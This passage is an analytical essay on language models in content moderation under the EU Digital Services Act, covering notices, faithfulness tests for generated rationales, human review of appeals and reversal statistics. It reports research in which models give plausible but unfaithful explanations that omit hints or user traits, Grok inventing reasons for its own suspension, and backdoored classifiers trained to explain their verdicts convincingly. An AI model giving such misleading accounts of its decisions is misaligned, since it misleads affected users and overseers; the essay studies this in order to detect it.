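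Ranucci and colleagues blame the database's design for part of this. Platforms must choose one of 17 overlapping categories. The catch-all category, "Other violation", has subcategories for nudity, age restrictions and prohibited goods, which other categories also cover. The removal of the Lagos reply would fit "Violence", but "Other violation" would be equally true, since breaking any specific rule also breaks the terms.

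To test the categories, Ranucci and colleagues had GPT-4.1 apply them to 447 policy documents from 31 large services. The model chose the catch-all category 1,330 times out of 6,225, more often than any other, although it had no legal risk to avoid. This is weak evidence, because in a sample checked by one human annotator, only about 30 percent of the model's choices matched the annotator's. The overlap in the published categories is more convincing because anyone can verify it.

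Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, reached a similar conclusion from the database's design and 3.52 billion statements covering 20 months. They found that the database lacks important data for scrutinising decisions, and they doubted the consistency and validity of what platforms report. These flaws do not excuse a poor notice to the student. The notice need not be limited to the database's 17 categories, and the platform already has the text of the rule because it put it in the model's prompt.

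### Whether detailed reasons help rule-breakers

Platforms argue that specific reasons teach people how to avoid detection, and X gave this explanation for withholding its spam prompts. The risk is real, because a spammer with 1,000 accounts could post slightly different versions of an advertisement, read the notices and keep the wording that got through. A notice of demotion would be especially useful to the spammer, because it reveals a penalty they might otherwise miss.

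Detailed notices may benefit spammers only slightly, however. Spammers can already see which of their posts disappear, and can use a second account to check how far their other posts spread. Ordinary users don't have the time or the extra accounts to do this, so they lose more when a platform gives no reasons. The database studies did not measure whether detailed notices increase evasion, so the size of the effect is unknown.

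A few DSA provisions reflect the argument. The spam exception keeps notices from the people most likely to exploit them. Under Article 42(5), the largest platforms may remove information from the public versions of their risk assessments and audit reports if publishing it might seriously weaken the security of their service, but they must give regulators the full versions. Article 40(5)(b) lets a platform ask for changes to a researcher's data request on similar grounds. onyxdigital describes Article 40(5)(b) as the only such provision in the DSA, but Article 42(5) is another.

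Article 17 contains no general security exception. Lawmakers wrote one for public reports and another for researchers' requests, so they probably left it out of Article 17 deliberately. A platform could plausibly argue that "reasonably possible under the given circumstances" lets it omit a sensitive detection signal, but the notice must still contain enough information for the user to contest the decision.

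Platforms can avoid most of the conflict by separating the reasons for a decision from the methods of detection. The notice should identify the post, the rule and the interpretation that led to the penalty. It can usually leave out the prompt, the numerical thresholds and the full list of signals. Telling the student that the model read "I will kill you" as a threat doesn't help anyone make threats undetected, because people who make threats already know which words they used.

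Explaining spam decisions takes more care, because the evidence is often a pattern across accounts. A platform could write, "We treated this reply as spam because other accounts posted almost the same text that day", without revealing how many copies triggered the check. A genuine user could then answer that the text was a popular song lyric. In Mekić's case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly required X to disclose the days of automated actions but not the exact times.

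## Checking whether a generated rationale gives the real reason

A notice can contain everything Article 17 requires and still give the wrong reason for a decision. A generated rationale is what a language model writes when a platform asks it to explain its own verdict. Like any model output, it can be wrong, even when the verdict is right.

The adequate notice to the Lagos student explained that the model had classified "I will kill you" as a threat and found no sign of a joke. That rationale is plausible, because most readers would find it convincing. It also matches the rule, because it cites the ban on violent threats and the facts relevant to it. But it is faithful only if those facts produced the verdict. If the model would have left the same reply up when it came from an account in Leeds, the rationale is unfaithful because it omits the location.

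Researchers measure plausibility and faithfulness separately. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a study of hate speech detection in several languages, scores plausibility by how closely the words in an explanation overlap with a reference set. It scores faithfulness from the model's confidence in its verdict, using two standard measures:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the whole post − confidence without the cited words

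sufficiency = confidence on the whole post − confidence on the cited words alone

Suppose a model is 95 percent confident that a post is hateful. If its confidence falls to 30 percent when the words cited in its rationale are removed, comprehensiveness is 65 points, so the model depended heavily on those words. If its confidence is 90 percent when it is given only those words, sufficiency is 5 points. Lower sufficiency scores are better because they mean the cited words alone produce nearly the same confidence as the full post.

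People easily mistake a rationale that matches the rule for one that gives the real reason. In a policy-as-prompt system, the prompt contains the rule, so the model can quote it regardless of why it reached its verdict. If Keydar and colleagues are right that models in effect apply millions of tiny unwritten rules, a rationale worded like the published rule may describe a procedure the model did not follow.

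### Before the verdict, after it or from another model

A model can write its reasoning before the verdict or explain the verdict afterwards, or a separate model can supply the explanation. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared all three arrangements in models that check chatbot conversations for harmful content, a task close to moderation. The table shows three models of about the same size.

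| When the explanation appears | Model | Time to verdict | Extra time for explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the verdict | GuardReasoner-8B | 792 ms | None |
| After the verdict | ThinkGuard-8B | 38 ms | 1,453 ms |
| On request, from a separate model | REALGUARD-8B | 57 ms | 245 ms |

Reasoning written before the verdict can affect it, because a language model generates each word based on the words before it. This order is therefore the most promising for faithfulness, but the reasoning can still omit something that influenced the verdict. An explanation written after the verdict may still be correct, but it cannot have contributed to the verdict and is generated to justify it.

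In REALGUARD, the main model reasons in internal numerical states that people cannot read, and a smaller model turns those states and the conversation into an explanation. The smaller model was trained to imitate shortened written rationales, so it may have learned more about what a good explanation looks like than about what the main model computed. Liu and colleagues report that up to 87.73 percent of its explanations were acceptable, but another language model scored them, and acceptability is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

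ThinkGuard reached its verdict about 20 times faster than GuardReasoner, so a platform that judges millions of posts has a strong reason to get the verdict first and generate explanations only for the users it penalises.

A model with no access to a decision can still generate plausible reasons for it, as Grok did after X briefly suspended its account in August 2025. One reply gave the cause as Grok's statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, according to PC Gamer's *AI chatbot once again transforms from super genius into stupid tool*. AFP reported that other replies cited technical bugs and X's rules on hateful conduct. Elon Musk called the suspension "a dumb error" and wrote that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". Platforms do suspend accounts for the kinds of reasons Grok gave, so a reader could not have used plausibility to tell which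 one, if any, was true.

Many current models first write a long working text, called a chain of thought, and then a short answer. A platform may send the user only the short answer, but it needs the whole chain of thought to check that answer. X apparently does not keep the whole chain for its reply scores. Onyx Digital Intelligence found that where the August 2026 code stores the model's reasoning beside a score, it stores only the last 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. Those characters may well contain the conclusion, but an auditor could not tell from them whether the model weighed the user's reputation in its opening lines.

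### A two-part test

A platform can test faithfulness without looking inside the model, by changing the case and running it again:

1. Draw a random sample of removals, with the full record, the rationale and the model settings for each.
2. Delete the passage that the rationale cites. The verdict should change, because the stated reason has gone.
3. Restore the passage and change a field that the rationale does not cite, such as location. The verdict should stay the same.
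4. Repeat both checks with harmless edits, such as deleting an uncited passage of similar length or changing the format of the location.

In the Lagos reply, deleting "I will kill you" leaves only "if you spoil the ending". A tester can avoid such fragments by substituting neutral words, such as "I will be annoyed".

Suppose a platform tests 500 removals. The deletion check fails in 90 of them (18 percent) because the model still removed the post without the passage it had cited. The swap check fails in 25 (5 percent) because the model kept the post when only the location changed. With a sample of this size, the true rates are probably between 15 and 22 percent for the deletion check and between 3 and 7 percent for the swap check.

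The 25 cases are fewer but more serious. In each, the removal may have depended on where the user lives, and the notice does not mention the user's location. If the platform removes a million posts a month, 5 percent would be 50,000 such notices.

In many of the 90 failures, the rationale may have been true but incomplete. For example, if a post contains both a threat and a slur, the rationale might cite only the threat. After the tester deletes the threat, the model should still remove the post because of the slur. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) warns more generally that toxicity explanations with several valid reasons are hard to test by feeding them back into the model.

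The reverse check helps separate these cases. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) run a classifier once without the quoted evidence and once with only that evidence. If the model removes a post containing only the threat, the threat was enough to justify the verdict. But in moderation this check can credit a rationale too easily, because "I will kill you" looks more like a threat on its own than beside a remark about spoilers.

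A better method is to read the rationale from the second run. If it now cites the slur, the tester deletes both passages and runs the case a third time. Suppose 60 of the 90 posts then stay up. Two violations explain those 60 removals, and the platform should have listed both in the notice, since a user who successfully disputes one would still lose. The other 30 posts (6 percent of the sample) need further review, because the model removed them for something that none of its rationales identified.

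The swap check needs a control because the sample contains only removals. Random variation can therefore change verdicts only from "remove" to "keep", so the tester cannot compare changes in both directions as in an ordinary paired test. If a harmless edit to the location field reverses 10 of the 500 verdicts, randomness and wording probably account for about 10 of the 25 failures, and the location itself for the other 15. Repeating the runs for each of the 25 would help show which failures the location caused.

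A rationale can pass both checks and still be unfaithful. The tester may have swapped the wrong field, or the model may have relied on the cited passage for a reason other than the one it gave. For example, the rationale might describe a threat against a person when the model was reacting to the word "kill". The tester can check this by changing the target, since "I will kill this character" contains the same word but threatens nobody. *Argument-Based Consistency* also reports the view that all such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not its inner reasoning. This limits what the tests prove, but a platform mainly needs to know how the verdict responds to the facts in the record, which these tests measure directly.

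### How often models omit what influenced them

Experiments on faithfulness usually add a cue to the prompt, select the cases in which it changes the answer, and count how often the model's explanation cites the cue as a reason. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on reasoning questions. For one cue, they arranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". Such cues reduced the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percent, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the cues.

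Reasoning models did better, but still poorly. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The models' unfaithful explanations were longer on average than their faithful ones, so a detailed rationale is no more trustworthy than a brief one.

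In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. This suggests that faithfulness can improve and that a platform should test the model it uses instead of relying on a general figure.

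Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the influence in about 87.5 percent of the models' working text but in only 28.6 percent of their final answers. If moderation models behave similarly, notices that show users only the final answer would often omit an influence acknowledged in the model's working text.

These percentages are less precise than they look because deciding whether a model has acknowledged a hint takes judgment. A response may mention the hint without indicating that the model used it. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

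In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) addressed that problem by counting only statements in which the model said it had decided to tailor its answer. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on subjects such as politics and ethics, along with evidence of what the user believed. The evidence came from either the user's message or a software tool, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

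All 15 models disclosed the tailoring less often when the evidence came from a tool rather than a message, and less often when they had to infer the belief from raw material. Averaged over both kinds of evidence, the gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Poor comprehension does not explain the omissions, since the 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the belief correctly more than 80 percent of the time.

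This result is worrying for moderation, where software may fetch an account record and pass the model raw profile text. The models tested were pleasing a user rather than judging one, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, moderation models would receive user metadata in the form they are least likely to acknowledge.

Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute every relevant fact to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer, but this did not reliably help. The gap in disclosure between evidence from the user's message and evidence from a tool narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less of the evidence from the user's message. A platform therefore cannot make its rationales faithful just by adding "state every factor you used" to the prompt.

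The closest precedent for the swap check is *Biases in the Blind Spot*, in which Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, changing one trait at a time. They reported a hidden bias only if the trait shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the models cited it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed. Dismissing the trait as irrelevant counted as citing it, but merely repeating it did not.

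In the loan task, adding a sentence about membership of a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where its decision had changed. For two otherwise identical applications, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one and said that good credit outweighed them in the other. Each explanation was reasonable on its own, so a reader would have to compare the two to find the problem.

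Of the combinations of model and trait for which Arcuschin and colleagues reported no hidden bias, they excluded 83 percent because the model mentioned the trait in its reasoning. A rationale that cites a trait may faithfully describe an unfair decision, so a decision can be unacceptable even if its rationale passes a faithfulness test.

### Badges and locked evidence

Studies of language models as judges of text are closer to moderation, because the model judges someone else's work. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to answers that GPT-4o and a Gemini model were comparing. The models preferred answers labelled as human to those labelled as written by a language model, and preferred both to answers of unknown origin. Their justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that an "expert" label carried more weight than a "human" one. It also found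 that two models changed 37 and 32 percent of their verdicts when the labels giving an answer's date changed, even though they acknowledged those labels.

A verified badge on a social media account is a similar label. None of these experiments tested badges in moderation, but they suggest that a platform should not assume badges have no effect just because the model's rationales don't mention them.

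In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare pairs of summaries, first with false authorship labels and then with the correct ones. The models changed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts after the correction, although the summaries had not changed. As a possible remedy, the researchers told the models to assess accuracy, completeness and other criteria in turn, but this made little difference.

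Tapwal and colleagues then required the models to quote their evidence first and base the verdict only on those notes, which could not be changed. Revisions fell to between 5 and 22 percent. Part of this improvement may come from caution, since the same procedure made the models declare most near-identical pairs a tie. A platform doesn't have that option, because it must either remove a post or keep it. The study gives no confidence intervals.

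The method is still worth trying in content moderation. A platform could have the model quote the relevant words and the part of the rule they might break, lock that evidence, and only then ask for a verdict. The platform should keep account data out of the first stage, because locking the evidence offers little protection if the user's location influenced which words the model quoted.

### Rationales for moderation verdicts

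Much less research covers rationales for moderation decisions, and no published study appears to have run both parts of the test on a platform's own removals. The available research gives several reasons not to judge rationales by reading them.

In their experiment on reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang compared different models' rationales using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning and gives a perfect match a score of 1. The average was about 0.91, even though the models often reached different verdicts. BERTScore tends to be high for any two English texts on the same subject, so the figure alone is weak evidence that the rationales were alike. But the rationales were also generic. One model's explanations of reclaimed uses referred to "communities" and "empowerment" without naming the community. If two models can give nearly the same reasons for opposite verdicts, the user can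 learn little from those reasons about why the post came down.

Chance and Chang also found that three of the model families produced nearly identical rationales each time they judged the same post. This consistency helps a platform that has to reproduce a notice, but it doesn't show that the rationale gives the real reason, since a model can repeat a false reason just as reliably.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that the models behind chatbots gave inconsistent reasons for refusing requests involving similar material, and that GPT-5 cited legal risks such as defamation far more often than GPT-4 had. The material came from Wikipedia, so serious legal risk seems unlikely. These refusals penalised nobody, but they show that a model can easily produce an official-sounding reason.

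Some tools now automate part of the checking. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) scores explanations of hate speech verdicts on whether they state a clear conclusion, quote words that affected the verdict, identify the targeted group and remain logically consistent. The measure of quoted words resembles the deletion check. The tool does not test whether a location or badge that the explanation leaves out changed the verdict, so a platform would need to add its own swap checks.

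Liu and Zou used rationales to detect models that an attacker has secretly trained to give a chosen verdict whenever a hidden phrase appears. When the phrase triggered the verdict, the model's rationale often lost its connection to the text, and measuring that loss caught more attacks than rival methods did. The method worked less well when the attacker had also trained the model to give convincing explanations. Even without an attacker, a platform that rewards its model for rationales that reviewers like may train it to produce rationales that hide the mismatch that would have revealed a bad verdict.

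### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

A platform might accept imperfect rationales if they helped people catch wrong decisions. In the most relevant experiment, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a simulated social network. Each participant saw 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to select the law that each illegal post broke. One group had no AI help, another received a single highlighted suggestion with a short rationale, and a third received arguments for and against several laws. For each participant with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

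| Share choosing the correct law | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| When the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |

The balanced arguments helped most when the AI's suggestion was wrong but close to the right answer, which is when people most need help. They helped in these cases even though the AI's strongest arguments were for the wrong law. When the AI was right, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The median time per decision rose from 204 to 236 seconds.

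The experiment does not show that the rationale itself misled people, because the group that received one was also the only group that saw a highlighted answer. The highlighting alone might have had much the same effect.

The participants also had to explain their reports. Better choices did not lead to better explanations, whose quality did not differ reliably among the three groups. The results therefore do not support the abstract's implication that a single suggestion can make users' explanations worse. The balanced arguments did not make people more lenient either. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 92 percent of the participants who saw both sides chose a severe penalty, compared with 82 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

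These participants were reporting other people's posts. Users disputing a penalty and trained reviewers might respond differently. Penalised users know what they meant by their posts and have a strong motive to question the AI, while a reviewer with hundreds of cases to clear has reason to accept a convincing answer.

Earlier experiments suggest that explanations may also lead reviewers to accept wrong decisions. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The same year, Buçinca and colleagues reduced this excessive trust with measures such as having people decide before seeing the AI's answer, but participants disliked the most effective designs. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely help unless they make the answer easier to verify.

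A moderation rationale that quotes the post and the rule can meet that last condition, because the reviewer can check both in seconds, but it can't meet it for an influence it leaves out. A reviewer who reads that "I will kill you" is a threat can compare the words with the conversation, but nothing in the rationale would prompt anyone to ask about Lagos. The safest design therefore has reviewers judge the post first, then read the rationale alongside the results of any swap check.

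### What the user needs from a reason

A decision is contestable if the affected person can find out the ground for it, dispute that ground and get the decision reconsidered. The ground has to meet four conditions, and a notice can fail any one of them.

| The ground must be | A notice that fails |
|---|---|
| Specific | "Your post goes against our Community Standards." |
| True | It cites the words of the post, but the location decided the case. |
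| Open to rebuttal | "Our systems found signs of untrustworthy behaviour." |
| Able to alter the result | It cites a threat but omits a slur that would keep the post down anyway. |

Language models make it easy to give users specific reasons, which is an improvement on stock notices. They do much less to ensure that those reasons are true, and a false, detailed reason may do more harm than a vague one. A user who receives a stock notice knows that the platform has not explained its decision, but a precise but false explanation can misdirect the user's complaint. The user may use the complaint to prove that the finale belongs to a television series, even though the model would remove the reply again because of the location.

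A platform can test whether answering the stated reason can change the verdict. It can take posts that human experts agree it wrongly removed, add the fact that answers the stated reason, and run the model again. For the Lagos reply, the added fact would be "The finale is the last episode of a television series". If the verdict rarely changes, either the stated reasons are not the ones that matter or the model is not taking the answers into account. The platform should also try false and irrelevant answers, because a model that reverses its verdict after every objection would make the process worthless to people targeted by threats.

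### Justification and cause

A platform could fairly object that these tests hold software to a standard that people have never met, because human moderators rationalise too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) acknowledges that people may lack direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected. A contractor who removes a post after 20 seconds may be no better at describing the real reason for the decision.

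The legal form of the objection is stronger. A court gives reasons to show that the law supports its judgment, and an appeal court asks whether those reasons are sound. It does not normally investigate whether the judge was tired or disliked the defendant's clothes. On this view, a platform must tell the user how the rule justifies the penalty but need not explain what caused the model's decision. If a post contains an obvious death threat and the notice cites it, it hardly matters which internal signals led the model to the right answer.

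This argument is persuasive for clear violations, and it shows why a platform does not need a complete account of the model's internal workings, which nobody could give and few users could use. The argument is much weaker in borderline cases, where the same facts can support either result. Claude Sonnet 4 had an acceptable justification for refusing the loan and another for granting it. When both outcomes can be justified, a justification cannot explain why this user got the worse one.

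The argument fails when an undisclosed user trait changed the verdict. Direct discrimination depends on what caused the decision. An employer who rejects a candidate because of ethnicity cannot escape liability by pointing out that the candidate lacked experience if others with the same experience got the job. Similarly, if the platform keeps "I will kill you if you spoil the ending" when the account is in Leeds but removes it when the account is in Lagos, the ban on threats does not justify the difference, whether or not discrimination law covers location.

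Other parts of the law also require more than a justification. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and Article 17 refers to the facts "relied on". Neither phrase describes a reason that the model composed afterwards and that didn't affect the result.

The comparison with people also overlooks that a platform can have a model decide a case again in seconds, with one detail changed and no memory of the first decision. A moderator cannot forget the first decision, so it is reasonable to ask more of the model. Before a platform sends a generated rationale as its reason, it should have evidence from regular samples that the verdict depends on the ground the rationale cites and does not change with user traits the rationale omits. If the platform cannot show this for some type of case, a person should decide those cases and write the reasons.

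## Running an internal appeal

Article 20 of the DSA sets the procedure for challenging a moderation decision inside the platform. It covers removal, demotion, suspension and loss of payments. Users whom the platform has penalised can use it, and so can people who reported a post that the platform left up. If the platform removes the Lagos student's joke during the exchange year in Lisbon, the student can complain, and if it leaves the joke up, the person who reported it as a threat can.

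The procedure has five steps:

1. The user complains online and free of charge. Users have at least six months to do so after the platform informs them of the decision.
2. The platform provides a form that is easy to find and lets the user explain and support the complaint.
3. The platform considers the complaint in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". The DSA sets no number of days.
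4. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform reverses its decision without undue delay.
5. The platform sends the user a reasoned decision and explains the remedies outside the platform.

Article 20(4), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, sets the standard of review. The platform must reverse a penalty if the complaint shows that the content was neither illegal nor against its terms, even if the first reviewer's mistake was understandable. It must also reverse a penalty if the user shows that their conduct "does not warrant the measure taken", so someone who did break a rule could still get a suspension lifted because it was too severe.

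Article 20(6) adds that qualified staff must supervise these decisions and that the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means" (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule does not require the decision to have a significant effect, so it protects the student even in a complaint about one joke.

### Whether a person must decide every complaint

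The wording of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves room for dispute about how much a person has to do. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that people must review the complaint-handling system as a whole, but not each complaint. They rely on Recital 58, which requires such systems to be "subject to human review where automated means are used".

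Griffin and Stallman's practical argument is stronger than their textual one. They argue that moderators already work too fast to think about individual cases, and that a duty to look at every complaint would mostly produce more rubber-stamping. They would rather have a smaller, better-paid group of experts examine representative samples of decisions and correct the faults they find in the system. But they think people who lose a whole account should be able to reach a human representative, except perhaps in cases such as spam.

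The text of Article 20(6) is hard to reconcile with this. It requires that staff supervise the decision and that the decision not be solely automated. If a model rejects a complaint and nobody opens the file, software alone made that decision, however well experts supervised the model. A recital can help interpret an article but can't remove one of its conditions. Until a court settles the point, a builder should assume that a person has to take part in every rejection.

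The cost is also lower than participants in the debate suggest. The largest platforms reported outcomes for 45.3 million EU complaints in the second half of 2025. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about 2.3 million hours, the work of roughly 2,700 full-time reviewers across all the companies. At ten minutes each, it would take about 8,900 reviewers. These estimates ignore training, management and the difficulty of staffing every language, but Griffin and Stallman's Verfassungsblog article puts Facebook's moderation workforce alone at 15,000.

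A platform should run the sample audits as well, but they can't replace individual review.

### What makes human review real

A person may open the file without contributing anything to the decision. In Mekić's case, the Amsterdam District Court looked for a reviewer who had all the relevant data and the authority to change the decision. A reviewer also needs enough time and a chance to judge the post before seeing the model's verdict.

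A platform can discourage reviewers from using their authority to reverse the model's verdict by scoring them on how often they agree with the model, or by asking for written reasons only when they reverse it. Requiring the same short explanation for either result removes part of the pressure to confirm.

The full record includes the post, the conversation around it, the version of the rule that the model applied, the notice and whatever the user has submitted. If the rule, the conversation and the complaint come to 400 words, an ordinary reader needs more than a minute and a half to read them. A contractor with 10 to 30 seconds could read perhaps 40 to 120 words, so a platform that allows no more time for appeals than for first decisions can't claim that anyone considered the user's argument.

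Hiding the verdict is meant to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to point out, compared with 3 percent for people without it.

Expertise helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

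People do not always defer to an algorithm's recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had given staff some wrong risk scores. The staff overrode wrong recommendations more often than correct ones, probably because they had other information about the families that helped them notice the errors. A moderation reviewer who receives only the post and the verdict has no other information to check the verdict against.

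In 2023 Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported three Dutch experiments in which people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, participants followed advice from either source more often when it matched an ethnic stereotype. A later experiment with civil servants did not find this effect, though it took place soon after a national scandal about discriminatory software. The possibility of such bias is still a good reason to withhold the student's location from the appeal reviewer unless it bears on the complaint.

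None of these experiments involved moderation appeals. The study by Sekwenz and colleagues comes closer because its participants judged posts. Fewer than half of them chose the correct law when the AI highlighted a wrong one.

Hiding the original verdict from an appeal reviewer is hard because every post in the queue is there because the model penalised it. A platform can mix in posts that it never penalised, so that a post's presence no longer gives away the verdict. The reviewer reads the post, the conversation and the rule, and records a view before the software shows the complaint and the original decision. The added posts take some reviewing time, but they also show which reviewers condemn harmless posts.

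### How often platforms reverse their decisions

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains that the DSA requires the largest platforms to report on moderation twice a year and other services once a year. The first reports in a common format, due in February 2026, include the number of complaints and their outcomes. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard used the reports for the second half of 2025 to calculate that the largest platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of 45.3 million decided complaints, or 39.1 percent.

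| Service | Complaints, in millions | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 | Not reported |
| TikTok | 15.4 | 46.2% |
| Instagram | 8.7 | 39.9% |
| YouTube | 7.0 | 9.6% |
| Facebook | 6.6 | 30.1% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 | 11.8% |

TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Facebook account for about 83 percent of the decided complaints, and TikTok alone accounts for about 40 percent of the reversals. Without TikTok, the overall reversal rate would be 35.5 percent. Few services are close to the average, however. YouTube reversed about one decision in ten, and SHEIN reversed more than nine in ten.

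The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million of 165 million contested decisions, or 30 percent, which is lower than Maynard's 39 percent. The Commission's total covers a longer period, so it is only a rough check. The two calculations may also treat missing outcomes differently. Maynard leaves out Google Search because it reported no outcomes, and including its complaints would lower the 39 percent to 28. Maynard also treats empty cells in the reports as zero, which could understate reversals if a platform had some but left the cell blank. Both figures depend on platforms' own reports, but either one means that users who complain win fairly often.

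Low reversal rates are especially hard to interpret. YouTube's 9.6 percent could mean that its first decisions are good, that its reviewers are reluctant to overrule them, or that many of the complaints are hopeless. Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. YouTube reported about 1.5 million such suspensions in the half-year, over 90 percent of the total for all the largest platforms. That supports the explanation that many complaints are hopeless, but YouTube itself decided which ones were unfounded.

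### Why reversals do not measure error

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts in a month. Users appeal 5,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 1,950 of them, or 39 percent. This rate can't be applied to all removals, because people who believe they broke no rule are more likely to appeal. The total number of mistakes may also be higher than 1,950, because some of the removals that nobody appealed may have been wrong.

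To find out about the other 995,000 removals, the platform has to draw a random sample of them and have careful reviewers judge each one. If 3 percent of the sample was wrong, the calculation is:

undetected errors = 995,000 × 0.03 = 29,850

share corrected = 1,950 / (1,950 + 29,850) = 6.1%

Appeals corrected about one mistake in sixteen, assuming the platform decided all 5,000 appeals correctly. A sample of 1,000 posts would be enough for a useful estimate of the error rate. If the decisions on 30 of them were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between about 2 and 4 percent, so appeals would have corrected roughly 5 to 9 percent of the errors.

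The share of errors that appeals correct depends heavily on how many people appeal. If users appealed 40,000 of the one million removals and won at the same 39 percent rate, the platform would reverse 15,600. If 3 percent of the other 960,000 removals were wrong, appeals would have corrected about 35 percent of all the errors.

Real platforms may be nearer the second case. There were about 4 complaints per 100 actions on Facebook, 6 on TikTok, 16 on Instagram and 23 on YouTube, using the actions that Trujillo and colleagues counted in the platforms' reports for the same half-year. These ratios are rough because some complaints came from people who wanted a post removed, and the actions include only those that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms. Even so, they suggest that most decisions go unchallenged.

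A platform can lower its number of reversals without improving its decisions by making the appeal form harder to find. If one language group appeals half as often as another, it will get half as many mistakes corrected even when its error rate is the same. The platform should therefore report, for each type of penalty, how many decisions users appealed, how many it reversed, and how many unappealed decisions a random audit found to be wrong.

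Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimates that wrongful removals made up less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That could still mean up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts. The percentage also doesn't show what share of removals were wrong, which is what a user whose post has been removed needs to know. Meta also disclosed that a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief part of the last quarter of 2025. Users affected by such a bug depend on the appeal system, however low the quarterly average is.

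### Meta's account bans

A wrongful ban is a severe test of an appeal system, because the user may lose the account needed to complain. In July 2025 the BBC reported that Meta had banned some Instagram users for alleged child sexual exploitation, then reinstated them after journalists asked about their cases.

The complaints continued in 2026, and Constantin summarises several cases from the New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband, who taught English to nearly a million followers, learned in March that Meta had flagged their accounts for fraud. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused and ruled out any further review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta staff on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened.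 More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals.

These cases are weak evidence against using language models as judges, because a Meta spokesman told the newspaper that older tools had banned all five accounts it asked about. But an appeal is meant to catch mistakes whichever tool made them, so the spokesman's answer does not explain why Rodney's documents made no difference.

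It is unclear whether people or models decide these appeals. In March 2026, Meta said that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Constantin describes the same announcement as giving AI more power to handle appeals. Both descriptions could be accurate if a model sorts or answers appeals first and only some reach the stage that Meta calls final. Users have reported refusals within moments of submitting an appeal, which suggests automation, although a hurried person could be nearly as quick. Meta could resolve this by publishing the share of refused account appeals that a person opened and the median time that person spent on them.

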